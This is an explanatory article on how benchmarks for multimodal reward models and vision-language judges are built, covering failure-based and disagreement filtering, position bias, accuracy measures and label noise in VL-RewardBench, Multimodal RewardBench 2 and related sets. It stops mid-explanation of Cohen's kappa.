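# Benchmarks for multimodal reward models built from examples that judges get wrong

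## What is a multimodal reward model, and how is one tested?

A multimodal reward model is a machine-learning model that scores or ranks responses to a prompt, where the prompt, the responses or both contain images. Developers use it as a stand-in for human opinion. A person can look at a photograph and say which of two descriptions is better, but it costs too much to have people judge everything that a vision-language model (which takes in images and text and writes text) produces during training. A reward model can judge any number of responses cheaply.

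Since late 2024, researchers have built benchmarks to test how far a reward model's verdicts can be trusted, using examples that existing models misjudge or disagree about. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,250 comparisons between answers to questions about images, most of them chosen because several small models had got them wrong. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) also includes images as responses. It has 1,000 expert-annotated comparisons for each of four tasks: generating an image from text, editing an image, producing text interleaved with images, and reasoning with the help of images.

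### What reward models are for

Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, used one reward model in three ways. During training, a chat model wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, adjusted the chat model to make high-scoring responses more likely while keeping it close to its starting version. After training, they used the reward model for Best-of-N, in which the chat model generates N responses to one prompt and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. They also used the reward model to score existing training data, and low scores helped them find examples with invented content, empty answers, or text unrelated to the image.

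Another use is evaluation. Developers often compare two chat models by having a third model judge their answers. The judge's mistakes can hide mistakes made elsewhere, such as in a reward model with the same flaw. Zang and colleagues removed training pairs in which the preferred response was much longer than the rejected one, so that their reward model would not mistake length for quality. When they left those pairs in, their chat model got better results, which they traced to benchmarks that use models such as GPT-4o as judges and give inflated scores to overlong answers.

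### A number for each response

One kind of reward model returns a single number, or scalar, for each response. Zang and colleagues built one from an already trained vision-language model by replacing its last layer, which normally produces words, with a "score head". The head averages the model's internal activations over all tokens of the prompt and the response and turns the average into a number r(x, y), where x is the prompt with its image and y is the response. They trained only the language part of the network and the new head, and left the part that processes images unchanged.

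The training data consist of comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to put a mark out of ten on either. A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, connects the comparisons to the numbers. Write y_w for the preferred response (the winner) and y_l for the rejected one (the loser). The model sets the probability that y_w wins at

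$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

If the two responses get equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss for that pair is 0.69. If the preferred response is two points ahead, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it is two points behind, the loss is 2.13, and the training step pushes the two scores strongly toward the opposite order.

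The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt changes nothing. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) concludes that a score of 0.8 does not have the same meaning for every prompt, and Zang and colleagues found that average scores differed between kinds of task. This does little harm in training and Best-of-N, which compare scores for the same prompt. Data cleaning is harder to justify because it treats a low score as a bad sign whatever the prompt. The loss does not guarantee this, although the practice seems to have worked.

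### A model prompted to compare

The other way is to ask a general vision-language model which response is better. This model, called a judge or generative reward model, receives the image, the question, both responses and an instruction to choose between them. The prompt in *Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) is typical. It instructs the model to be strict and fair, lists the criteria (correctness with respect to the image, completeness, relevance, clarity and no unsupported claims), and requires a reply in a fixed format with the winner, A or B, and a brief reason. In the same paper, asking two Qwen3-VL models for a verdict without a reason lowered accuracy by 2.2% for the smaller model and 4% for the larger.

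A judge can work without special training, but some are trained for the task. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo et al., 2026) describes the usual training objective, which raises the probability that the model's verdict token (A or B) matches the recorded human preference. Many recent judges also write out their reasoning before the verdict, and reinforcement learning rewards them when the verdict matches.

Papers disagree about which design is standard. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), the predecessor of the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, tested only judges, because few scalar models for images were public and anyone can turn a vision-language model into a judge with a prompt. Wang and colleagues describe a shift of the whole field from scalar to generative models, but *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, some months later, calls the scalar scorer standard.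 Both designs are in use. To rank eight candidate responses, a scalar model makes eight passes, one for each response, while a judge that compares every pair makes 28.

### One pair, worked through

Every test is made up of preference pairs. A preference pair (x, y_w, y_l) consists of a prompt x, a response y_w labelled preferred and a response y_l labelled rejected. Laskar and colleagues print an example from VL-RewardBench in which the image shows a dog on grass, tied to a wooden bench by an orange leash. The prompt asks "What are the main objects or subjects in the image?" and requests detail. Both responses mention the dog, the leash and the bench. Response A adds that the setting might be a park, while Response B adds a table or picnic bench and says the wooden bench is inscribed "WATSON BOWL". Response A is labelled preferred because the inscription does not exist, and researchers call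 an invented detail like this a hallucination.

Suppose, for illustration, that a scalar model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 1.9. This ranks the pair wrongly, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of σ(−0.7), or about 0.33, that A is better. In training, the loss on this pair would be 1.10. In testing, the pair counts as one error, just as it would if B had scored only 0.01 higher than A.

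A judge gets both responses at once. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, chose A and gave B's invented inscription as the reason. Laskar and colleagues then translated the question and both responses into French but left the image unchanged. The same model chose B, this time giving as the reason that B had identified the inscription correctly. B is tempting because it is more specific, and a judge can tell that the extra detail is wrong only by checking the bench in the image.

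### Accuracy, chance and averages

Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the model agrees with the label. For a scalar model and n pairs,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i, y_{w,i}) > r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big],$$

and for a judge the condition in the brackets becomes "the verdict names y_w". Since each pair has two possible outcomes, a coin gets 50%, and 50% is the chance level against which every score has to be read. A judge at 60% has caught only a fifth of what separates a coin from a perfect score.

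Some judges score well below 50%, the rate expected from guessing, which can mean that they systematically prefer the wrong response. In Multimodal RewardBench, some pairs concern a photograph of a person and a question such as whether the person is rich or poor, and the preferred response is "unclear". LLaVA-1.5-13B, an open model from 2023, agreed with the label on 20% of these pairs. Formatting can also lower a score. Laskar and colleagues count a reply as wrong when their software cannot extract a verdict from it, so a judge that ignores the required format loses points regardless of how well it understands the image.

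Benchmarks mix categories of very different sizes. VL-RewardBench has 749 pairs about hallucinations, 318 that require reasoning and 183 with general instructions, so overall accuracy mostly measures how well a judge detects hallucinations. Li and colleagues therefore recommend the macro average, which is the mean of the accuracies on each category. Switching to it can reverse a ranking. In their 2024 results, Molmo-7B was ahead of Pixtral-12B on overall accuracy (37.5% to 35.8%) but behind it on the macro average (39.7% to 40.4%). The macro average is also noisier, because each general pair counts about four times as much as a hallucination pair, and the accuracy of random guessing on only 183 pairs has a standard deviation of 3.7 points.

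### Position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a response because it comes first or second. *OSCAR* (2026), a study of judges that compare texts, describes an extreme case in which a judge sees the same two responses in both orders and picks whichever response comes first in more than 99% of judgments.

An ordinary scalar model scores each response in a separate pass, so the order of the responses doesn't affect its scores. Order could matter for newer designs that put all the candidates in one input, such as the model in *You Only Judge Once* (2026), which scores them in a single pass to save computation.

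The usual remedy for judges is to show both orders. Laskar and colleagues ran every pair in the original and the reversed order and reported the average accuracy, so a judge that always picks the first response scores exactly 50%. Li and colleagues ran each pair five times in random order and took the majority verdict. Yasunaga and colleagues shuffled the responses once, when they built the benchmark. Shuffling keeps position bias from raising a judge's accuracy over the whole set, but the verdict on any single pair can still depend on the order in which its responses were shown.

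Laskar and colleagues measure the bias as the difference in accuracy between the two orders. On VL-RewardBench, translated into 25 languages, the difference was 2.5 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 36 points for the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B, although the two models had nearly the same accuracy (62.2% and 61.9%). This measure can miss the bias, however. If the preferred response comes first in exactly half of the pairs, a judge that always picks the first response scores 50% in either order, so the difference is zero.

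Counting how many verdicts stay the same when the two responses are swapped avoids this. The twelve text judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) favoured the first response only modestly on average, yet they kept their verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons, compared with 50% for random guessing. *Becoming Experienced Judges* (2025) uses a stricter score, pair accuracy, which credits a judge only if it is right in both orders. Random guessing scores 25% on this measure, and a judge that always picks the first response scores zero. Published scores on the same benchmark can therefore differ because of the protocol alone, so a comparison between two papers should begin with their protocols.

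### The older preference data

Such a test needs labelled pairs, and many were available by 2024. Li and colleagues pooled about 100,000 pairs from five existing collections. A sixth collection, MLLM-as-a-Judge, was already a benchmark for judges. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, it has models both score single responses and compare pairs. The six collections differ in where their labels came from.

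| Collection | Content | Origin of the label |
|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | General questions about images | GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model of 2023, working from fixed templates |
| WildVision | Questions from the public | Users of an online demo, who gave their preferences |
| POVID | Descriptions of image content | The construction itself: noise injected into a correct description makes the rejected response |
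| RLAIF-V | Questions about image content | An AI pipeline that divides the task of checking a response for faithfulness to the image |
| RLHF-V | Questions about image content | Human annotators |
| MLLM-as-a-Judge | Academic tasks such as captioning | Human annotators, whose judgments serve as the standard for those of the models |

Developers also train reward models on most of this material. Zang and colleagues include WildVision, VLFeedback and RLAIF-V in their training data and report results on VL-RewardBench, which draws on all three. Unless developers remove the shared pairs, a model may score higher partly because it saw those pairs in training.

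One criticism of using these data as tests concerns the labels written by AI systems. Li and colleagues object that AI annotators favour model-generated text and certain styles, and Yasunaga and colleagues that earlier tests of vision-language judges lacked labels from human experts. If GPT-4V wrote the labels, accuracy measures agreement with GPT-4V, so a judge is marked right when it repeats GPT-4V's mistakes and wrong when it avoids them.

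Newer models still have this problem, at least in text. In *PRIMEAPE*, ten of the twelve judges chose the longer response more often than people did on the same comparisons. In nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related text generator, the judge favoured the related model's output by 5 to 11 points, and the largest preference was GPT-5's for responses by GPT-4. Llama-3.3-70B slightly disfavoured its own responses, so a single standard correction would not work for every judge. The concern about judge bias applies fully to VLFeedback and RLAIF-V, but hardly to RLHF-V, WildVision or MLLM-as-a-Judge, whose labels come from people. POVID needs no annotator's opinion, but the errors in its rejected responses are planted and may not resemble those that models make on their own.

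The other complaint is that many of the pairs are easy. Li and colleagues argue that conventional tasks rely on simple questions, which no longer separate strong models. When they drew pairs at random, Gemini models from 2024 already scored above 95%. Scores that high make it hard to tell judges apart. Two judges at 96% and 97% on 1,250 pairs differ by about a dozen verdicts, and if 3% of the labels are wrong, those errors could account for most of the gap between either score and 100%.

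## How are the hard examples chosen?

Both main benchmarks started from far more comparisons than they needed, and existing models judged every candidate pair to determine which ones went further. Li and colleagues kept the pairs on which four small models all contradicted the preference label, a method called failure-based selection. Hu and colleagues used disagreement filtering, which drops the pairs on which nearly all of nine judges chose the same response, whether or not it was the better one. Disagreement filtering therefore drops a pair that every judge gets wrong, while failure-based selection keeps it.

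### Failure-based selection in VL-RewardBench

Li and colleagues assembled a source pool of roughly 100,000 labelled pairs. More than 90% came from three hallucination collections (POVID, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V), which they included in full. They also took 6,484 English-language pairs from WildVision and 681 pairs from the part of VLFeedback that people had already verified.

Four vision-language models acted as judges: LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.6-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Each has about seven billion parameters, compared with 90 billion for the largest open models of 2024 that Li and colleagues later tested.

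1. Each model judged each pair three times, with the order of the two responses drawn at random each time.
2. The majority of the three verdicts became that model's judgment of the pair.
3. The pair stayed in only if all four models' judgments contradicted the label.

In symbols, let e_{m,k} be 1 if the k-th verdict of model m contradicts the label, and 0 if it agrees. The rule keeps a pair when

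$$\sum_{k=1}^{3} e_{m,k} \ge 2 \quad \text{for every model } m = 1, \dots, 4.$$

A pair was removed if any one model judged it correctly twice, so at least 8 of the 12 verdicts on each surviving pair were wrong according to its label. Filtering a pool of 100,000 pairs this way took 1.2 million judgments and left 3,785 pairs.

Showing the two responses in random order reduces the influence of position bias on the selection but does not remove it. For one pair in four, the order is the same in all three trials, so a model that always picks the first response gives the same verdict each time. Whether or not the orders match, the majority verdict of such a model is wrong on about half of the pool, regardless of what the images show.

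Some of the 3,785 pairs must also have been selected because all four filter models got them wrong by chance. On pairs drawn at random from the same sources, Qwen2-VL-7B and a sister version of the LLaVA-OneVision filter model chose correctly about two thirds of the time. If all four filter models were wrong on a third of the pool and their errors were independent, they would all be wrong on one pair in 81, or about 1,200 pairs. If the two older LLaVA models did no better than guessing, the figure would be one in 36, or about 2,800.

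The filter found more pairs than either estimate, so the four models probably tend to fail on the same pairs. Li and colleagues were looking for this overlap, which could come from the pairs being hard but could also come from similarities between the models. Three of the four belong to the LLaVA family, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B uses the same language model, Qwen2, as Qwen2-VL-7B. A wrong label can also make several competent judges appear to fail on the same pair, so people had to check every selected pair, and 932 remained.

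General pairs made up about 7% of the pool but 20% of these 932, so they were roughly three times as likely to be selected. The annotators also recorded what was wrong with the rejected response in 895 pairs. In 531, the error concerned whether something exists in the image, and in 184 the response misread text, a position, a scene or a face. Wrong attributes such as colour account for 69 pairs, wrong counts for 60, and other errors for 51. Across the whole benchmark, the median question has 9 words and the median response has 99, and the typical task is to find a false detail in a paragraph that is otherwise fine.

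### Why use weak models as the filter?

Li and colleagues hypothesized that when several small models fail on the same pair, the likely cause is a fundamental limitation that larger models share. They had two objections to collecting whatever the best current model gets wrong instead. Those pairs might become obsolete as models improve, and one model's failures may come from its own peculiarities rather than from what makes visual judgment difficult.

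The objection about peculiarities is a good reason to use several filter models, since requiring four failures removes pairs that only one model misreads. But several frontier models would work just as well.

The objection about obsolescence applies to filter models of any size. It arguably applies more to weak ones, because the mistakes of a 7-billion-parameter model should be the first to disappear in larger models.

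Using weak models to choose the pairs therefore makes sense only if larger models also get those pairs wrong. Li and colleagues tested this by running larger judges on the finished set.

Another advantage of weak filter models is that a smaller share of their apparent errors comes from wrong labels in the data. When a judge is as accurate as Gemini 1.5 Pro is on randomly drawn pairs, wrong labels could account for most of its apparent errors, and a filter that used it would select those mislabeled pairs.

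### The reasoning questions take a separate route

The other 318 pairs in VL-RewardBench did not go through the four filter models. Li and colleagues started from 1,568 single-image questions in MMMU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many academic subjects, and 1,546 problems in MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams. They took only the MathVerse versions that rely heavily on the diagram. Both datasets supply correct answers but no responses to compare, so three commercial models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) wrote them.

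Two responses to a question could form a pair only if they had nearly the same length. With l₁ and l₂ as their word counts, the condition was

$$\frac{|l_1 - l_2|}{\min(l_1, l_2)} < \tau, \qquad \tau = 0.1.$$

The two responses in a pair must differ in length by less than 10% of the shorter one (τ = 0.1). A 200-word response can be paired with one of 219 words, but not 220. This limit is meant to keep a judge from scoring well just by favouring long or short answers. A smaller τ would control length more tightly but leave fewer and less varied pairs. At 0.1, the rule produced 1,204 candidate pairs. GPT-4o, given the correct answer, then drafted a preference label for each pair, and people made the final decision.

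These pairs are difficult because of the questions and the quality of the models that answered them. A pair could be included without any judge getting it wrong. This complicates comparisons between categories, because a judge's lower accuracy on hallucination pairs than on reasoning pairs may reflect how the pairs were selected as well as the task.

The length rule does not apply to the 932 pairs from the older collections. Across the whole benchmark, Li and colleagues found that the difference in word count between the preferred and rejected responses centres on zero. Always choosing the longer response should therefore give a judge little advantage overall, though the two responses in a pair can still differ greatly in length.

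### Disagreement filtering in Multimodal RewardBench 2

Hu and colleagues had no labels yet, so they could not select failures in the same way. They collected new responses from recent models and ran their filter before anyone had compared the responses. They used it to decide which pairs were worth the time of annotators, who earned $85 an hour.

The researchers sampled 1,000 prompts for each task, mostly from the test portions of existing benchmarks, and generated responses with 7 to 11 models per task. They also wrote new prompts for image editing. The final set includes 114 prompts with a lot of text in the image, as on a product poster, and 178 that combine two or three input images. Even strong models did poorly on some tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, for example, often produced the wrong number of images. For these tasks, the researchers added agents that use a language model to plan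 the response and call image generators as tools.

Nine judges then compared the responses. Five were commercial models (GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four were open ones (Gemma 3 in sizes of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B). Each judged every pair in both orders, which makes 18 verdicts. If n_A verdicts favour response A and n_B favour response B, the filter drops the pair when

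$$\frac{\max(n_A, n_B)}{18} \ge 0.9.$$

A pair is excluded only if at least 17 of its 18 verdicts agree, since 90% of 18 is 16.2.

This filter is lenient, and position bias makes it more lenient. A judge that always picks the first response votes for A in one order and B in the other, so it adds one dissenting verdict to every pair. Two such judges would keep every pair in, however obvious the better response. Guessing has a similar effect. Suppose seven judges agree completely and the other two guess. The chance that at most one of the guessers' four verdicts differs from the other judges' choice is 5 in 16, so about 69% of the pairs on which the seven agree would still pass the filter.

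It is hard to tell how close the real panel came to this. Gemma 3 4B scored between 51% and 52% on the finished benchmark's three generation tasks, but it presumably did better before the filter removed the easy pairs. Hu and colleagues argue that the high threshold means the filter removes only near-trivial pairs, and that the variety of judges limits the bias from any one model. The arithmetic supports the claim about the threshold, but it also means that a pair's presence in the benchmark is only weak evidence that strong judges find it hard.

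Much of the difficulty may come from the responses themselves. Hu and colleagues report that both responses come from the same model in 57.4% of pairs, which tends to make the differences between them subtler. Their accuracy breakdowns are consistent with that figure for the three generation tasks, but imply that only about a quarter of the reasoning pairs come from the same model.

The reasoning task is also built differently, and Hu and colleagues describe no disagreement filter for it. Its questions have known answers, so annotators assessed responses one at a time, and the researchers then paired them. The preferred response gives the correct answer, and all three annotators found its reasoning free of major errors. In 676 pairs, the rejected response gives a wrong answer. In the other 324, it gives the correct answer, but all three annotators found major errors in its reasoning, so a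 judge that checks only the final answer can't tell the two responses apart.

Some responses in this task include images that the model drew or edited while working on the problem. In 297 of the benchmark's pairs, one response includes such images and the other is text only. The text-only response is better in 153 of these pairs and the response with images in 144, so a judge that always chose the response with images would score slightly below 50%.

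### One pair under both rules

Li and colleagues print a pair of responses to a question about how many cows are eating in a photograph. The preferred response says five, and the rejected response, which someone made by altering a correct answer, says six. Under failure-based selection, this pair went forward to the human check because the filter models got it wrong.

Suppose the nine judges of Hu and colleagues saw the same pair and all chose six in both orders. All 18 verdicts would agree, so disagreement filtering would drop the pair as easy. If one judge counted correctly and chose five both times, only 16 of the 18 verdicts (89%) would agree, and the pair would stay. In failure-based selection, by contrast, a single correct model would cause the pair to be removed.

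| Verdicts of the filter models | Failure-based selection | Disagreement filtering |
|---|---|---|
| All choose five (correct) | Drops the pair | Drops the pair |
| All choose six (wrong) | Keeps the pair | Drops the pair |
| One always chooses five, the rest always choose six | Drops the pair | Keeps the pair |

The two rules can give the same result for a pair when each model's verdicts vary. If each of Li and colleagues' four models had chosen six twice and five once, two thirds of the verdicts would be wrong, and both failure-based selection and a 90% threshold would keep the pair.

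The better rule depends on the benchmark's purpose. Hu and colleagues want to tell judges apart, and a pair that all nine judges get wrong doesn't affect their ranking because it lowers every score by the same amount. But such a pair would reveal a blind spot that the judges share, which a developer cannot avoid by switching among them. It could also separate the nine from a later judge that gets the pair right.

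Dropping unanimous pairs saves annotators work, since the judges are probably right about the great majority of them and nobody can pick out the mistakes without labels. If the judges were right on 98% of these pairs, annotators would have to compare about 50 to find one mistake. Labelling a random sample of the dropped pairs would take less work than labelling them all, and would give an estimate of how many shared errors the filter removes.

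Failure-based selection, by contrast, finds errors that all four small models share, but it discards every pair that even one of them judged correctly, including pairs that might separate stronger judges. Neither rule produces a representative sample, so a judge's accuracy on either benchmark may differ from its accuracy on ordinary comparisons.

### Benchmarks that rely less on judges' mistakes

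Multimodal RewardBench filters for difficulty in two areas, knowledge and mathematics, which supply 1,144 of its 5,211 pairs. It does not filter any pairs by judges' verdicts. For each prompt in these areas, Yasunaga and colleagues picked one of six models at random and generated ten responses. They discarded the prompt if all ten were correct or all ten were wrong, which removed 20% of the prompts. Otherwise they paired a correct response with an incorrect one. Because both came from the same model, a judge could not rely on differences in style between models.

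If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, and the ten attempts are independent, the prompt survives with probability

$$1 - p^{10} - (1-p)^{10}.$$

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that ten independent answers include both a correct and an incorrect one is 99.8% for p = 0.5, 65% for p = 0.9 and about 10% for p = 0.99. The filter is therefore more likely to keep questions that the model answers inconsistently. The answers to these questions aren't necessarily hard to judge, since a wrong answer to a difficult question may contain an obvious mistake.

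The rest of the benchmark has no comparable filter. For 1,277 general pairs, two randomly chosen models answered each prompt and annotators compared the results. The 1,200 visual question-answering pairs match the correct short answer with an incorrect option or number. Another 1,008 pairs concern social bias and hateful memes, and 582 concern code. When the code task is to reproduce an image in LaTeX, a typesetting language, the rejected code must produce an image whose similarity to the original is below 0.7. This rule excludes near misses, which probably makes the pairs easier.

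Annotators judged only 2,421 pairs, or 46%, although Yasunaga and colleagues call the whole benchmark expert-annotated. The labels for the other pairs come from answers or code in existing datasets, or from the similarity rule. The public release leaves out the 500 meme pairs because of their licence.

In *VLRMBench*, Ruan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had a filter model answer questions instead of judging responses. They gathered 16,550 questions on mathematics, hallucination and the comparison of several images. Qwen2-VL-7B, also one of Li and colleagues' filter models, tried each question without the image and then with it. The researchers removed questions the model answered correctly without the image, which seemed not to need one, and questions it answered correctly with the image, which seemed too easy. This left 6,715 questions.

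A larger model, QVQ-72B-preview, then wrote out its reasoning for these questions, and the researchers discarded the cases where its final answer was wrong. This left questions that were too hard for the small model but that the large one could answer. GPT-4o then divided the reasoning into steps, and further filtering and a manual review left 1,000 examples.

From these, Ruan and colleagues made 12,634 test questions, mostly by introducing errors. In the basic task, GPT-4o corrupts some of the steps, and the judge must mark each step 1 if it contains an error and 0 if it does not. Variants add redundant text, confident wording, invented objects or wrong spatial relations. These step-level tasks make up 5,722 of the questions. In another 2,986, the judge scores an original piece of reasoning and a corrupted version, which is close to judging an ordinary preference pair. In 2,416 more, the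 judge predicts whether an unfinished piece of reasoning will lead to the right answer, and in the remaining 1,510 it explains or corrects an error.

Step-level labels can show where in a solution a judge goes wrong, which a choice between two whole responses cannot. But the filter selected difficult questions before the errors were added, so an added arithmetic error may be easy to spot even in the solution to a hard geometry problem.

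MM-RLHF-RewardBench, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues released in 2025, has 170 samples drawn from a collection of human rankings. Its stricter measure, Acc+, counts a sample as correct only if the model orders every pair of responses in it correctly. If people ranked three responses A, B, C from best to worst and a model ranks them A, C, B, the model gets two of the three pairs right but receives no credit under Acc+.

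The chance level for Acc+ is below 50% whenever a sample has more than two responses. With three responses, a judge that guesses on each pair separately succeeds one time in eight. A scalar model with random scores succeeds one time in six, because its scores always form a consistent order. A judge that is right on 80% of pairs, with independent errors, would get an Acc+ of 51% on three-response samples. With 170 samples, a score near 50% has a standard error of almost 4 points, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better.

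| Benchmark | Source | Selection rule | Size | Origin of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, general and hallucination | Five preference collections | All four small models contradict the label | 932 pairs | Source collections, with a human check |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | MMMU-Pro and MathVerse, with new responses | Lengths differ by less than 10% | 318 pairs | GPT-4o drafts, people decide |
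| Multimodal RewardBench 2, generation | Existing and new prompts, with new responses | Fewer than 90% of 18 verdicts agree | 3,000 pairs | Three annotators per pair |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2, reasoning | Existing questions, with new responses | Sound response against one with a wrong answer or flawed reasoning | 1,000 pairs | Known answers and three annotators per assessed response |
| Multimodal RewardBench | Existing datasets, partly with new responses | Mixed results over ten attempts, for knowledge and mathematics only | 5,211 pairs | Annotators for 46%, existing data or automatic rules for the rest |
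| VLRMBench | Eight question datasets | Qwen2-VL-7B fails and QVQ-72B-preview succeeds | 12,634 questions | Mostly planted errors, with a human check of the original reasoning |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | MM-RLHF collection | No selection by judges' failures | 170 samples | Human rankings |

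## What does human verification add, and how reliable are the labels?

Failure-based selection keeps a pair when the filter models contradict its label. If the label is wrong, the filter counts a correct judgement as a failure. The pairs that look hardest therefore include an unusually large share of labelling mistakes, and a benchmark built directly from the filter's output would penalise judges for correct answers on those pairs.

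Human verifiers remove many of these mistakes by discarding selected pairs whose label is wrong or unclear. In the filtered part of VL-RewardBench, they discarded three quarters of the pairs. Benchmark developers publish agreement figures, but it is hard to work out from them how many bad labels remain.

### Why selection on failure gathers bad labels

As an illustration, suppose that 5% of the labels in a pool of 100,000 pairs are wrong, and that the filter models contradict 80% of the wrong labels, because they usually pick the better response, and 10% of the right ones. The filter then selects 4,000 pairs with wrong labels and 9,500 with right labels. About 30% of the selected pairs therefore have wrong labels, compared with 5% of the pool.

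Write p for the share of wrong labels in the pool, a for the share of wrong labels that the models contradict, and b for the share of right labels that they contradict. The share of wrong labels in the selection is

$$\frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}.$$

For a given pool, the share of wrong labels in the selection depends only on the ratio of a to b, which is 8 in this example. Requiring several models to fail on the same example can raise that ratio. Suppose each model picks the better response two thirds of the time. With one filter model, the ratio is 2 and wrong labels make up 9.5% of the selection. With four models whose errors are independent, a is 16/81 and b is 1/81, so the ratio is 16 and the share rises to 46%.

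Li and colleagues kept a pair only if all four filter models failed on it, because they wanted pairs that are hard for every model. This requirement can also increase the share of mislabelled pairs. Real models make overlapping mistakes, which raises b and reduces this effect.

### Evidence from ImageNet

The same problem affects labels for photographs. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-annotated the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet-1k, a standard test in which a model assigns each image to one of 1,000 classes. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong.

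They also describe an earlier case study of difficult images on which GPT-4o disagreed with trained annotators. When the annotators looked again, they admitted a mistake or added GPT-4o's answer to their own in about half of the cases. On these images, a disagreement was therefore about as likely to come from a wrong or incomplete label as from a mistake by GPT-4o.

Wrong labels also tended to occur on images that are hard to classify. Among images with a single correct class, the ten models in the study scored 77% to 97% where the old label was right, but only 36% to 46% against the corrected label where the old one was wrong. If the same is true of preference pairs, filter models would contradict fewer than 80% of the wrong labels. If they contradicted 50%, wrong labels would make up 21% of the selection in the example above, still four times their share of the pool.

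Volkov and colleagues then estimated the label errors in six test sets derived from ImageNet. For each set, they took the images on which two dissimilar models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, agreed and measured how often their answer contradicted the label. Since two models can share a mistake, they also used the corrected ImageNet labels to measure how often the shared answer was wrong on ImageNet images from the same classes. They attributed the difference between the two rates to label errors.

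| Test set | Images on which both models agree | Shared answer contradicts the label | Shared answer is wrong on corrected ImageNet | Estimated label errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 3,541 of 7,500 | 14.8% | 2.6% | 433 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 33,120 of 50,889 | 13.4% | 4.7% | 2,861 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 6,801 of 10,000 | 11.2% | 4.7% | 436 |
| ObjectNet | 11,916 of 18,574 | 9.0% | 5.3% | 436 |
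| ImageNet-R | 22,622 of 30,000 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 456 |
| CounterAnimal | 10,444 of 13,334 | 4.8% | 2.0% | 293 |

ImageNet-A is the clearest case of selection by failure, since it consists of photographs that a standard classifier got wrong. It also has the largest difference between the two rates, at 12 percentage points. But ImageNet-V2, which was built by copying the original ImageNet procedure, has a difference of more than 6 points, so selection by failure is not the only source of bad labels.

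The estimate for ImageNet-A is also the least reliable. Volkov and colleagues call their error counts lower bounds, assuming that the two models behave the same way on ImageNet and the derived sets. But two later models may well make the same mistake on photographs chosen because a classifier misclassified them, and the method would then count some of these shared mistakes as label errors.

### How people checked VL-RewardBench

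Li and colleagues put the 3,785 pairs that came out of their filter through three checks.

1. They compared the label with the image and the responses. They discarded the pair if the preferred response was worse than the rejected one, or if both were incorrect.
2. They discarded pairs that had no clear answer. These included two correct responses that differed only in style, images of poor quality, and questions that needed more than graduate-level knowledge.
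3. They recorded what kind of error the rejected response made, such as a wrong count or an object that isn't in the image.

Three of the paper's authors made the initial annotations. Two more reviewed the pairs that remained, and the group settled disagreements by discussion. This left 932 pairs, or 25%.

The checkers discarded pairs with wrong labels rather than swapping the labels. This makes sense because all four filter models had already chosen the better response in these pairs, so the pairs would have been easy with the correct labels.

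Checking a pair took about 65 seconds, so one pass over the 3,785 pairs took roughly 68 hours. Checking the whole source pool would have taken about 1,800 hours, which is the practical reason to let models choose the pairs first. But 65 seconds is quick for a pair. The median response in the benchmark has 99 words, so reading two at 240 words a minute takes about 50 seconds, which leaves 15 for the image and the decision. Checkers could save time when the two responses share most of their text.

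The filter could have collected at most 2,853 pairs with wrong labels, because that is the total number discarded, and many of those pairs were discarded for other reasons, such as a blurred image. The discarded pairs amount to less than 3% of the source pool, so a small proportion of bad pairs in the older collections would have been enough to fill most of the filter's output.

When bad pairs outnumber good ones, even careful checkers can leave a noticeable number in the final set. If every discarded pair was bad and the checkers missed 5% of all bad pairs, the filter would have selected about 3,003 bad pairs, and 150 of them would remain, making up 16% of the final 932. With a 2% miss rate, 58 would remain (6%). If only half of the discarded pairs were bad, a 5% miss rate would leave 75 (8%). These figures are illustrative, but they show why a 25% survival rate doesn't by itself guarantee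 clean labels.

The effect on scores depends on how the remaining errors are spread. If a share e of the labels is wrong, and these errors are unrelated to a judge's own mistakes, a judge whose true accuracy is t will have a measured accuracy of

$$t(1-e) + (1-t)e.$$

If 8% of the labels are wrong (e = 8%), a perfect judge scores 92%, and judges with true accuracies of 90% and 80% score 83.6% and 75.2%. The judges stay in the same order, but the gap between the last two shrinks from 10 points to 8.4. A judge that guesses still scores 50%, so label noise lowers the scores of the best judges most.

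### What a kappa of 0.70 means

Li and colleagues measured how well their annotators agreed on a subset of 100 samples. They report Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two people for the agreement that chance alone would produce. If p_o is the observed share of cases on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance, then

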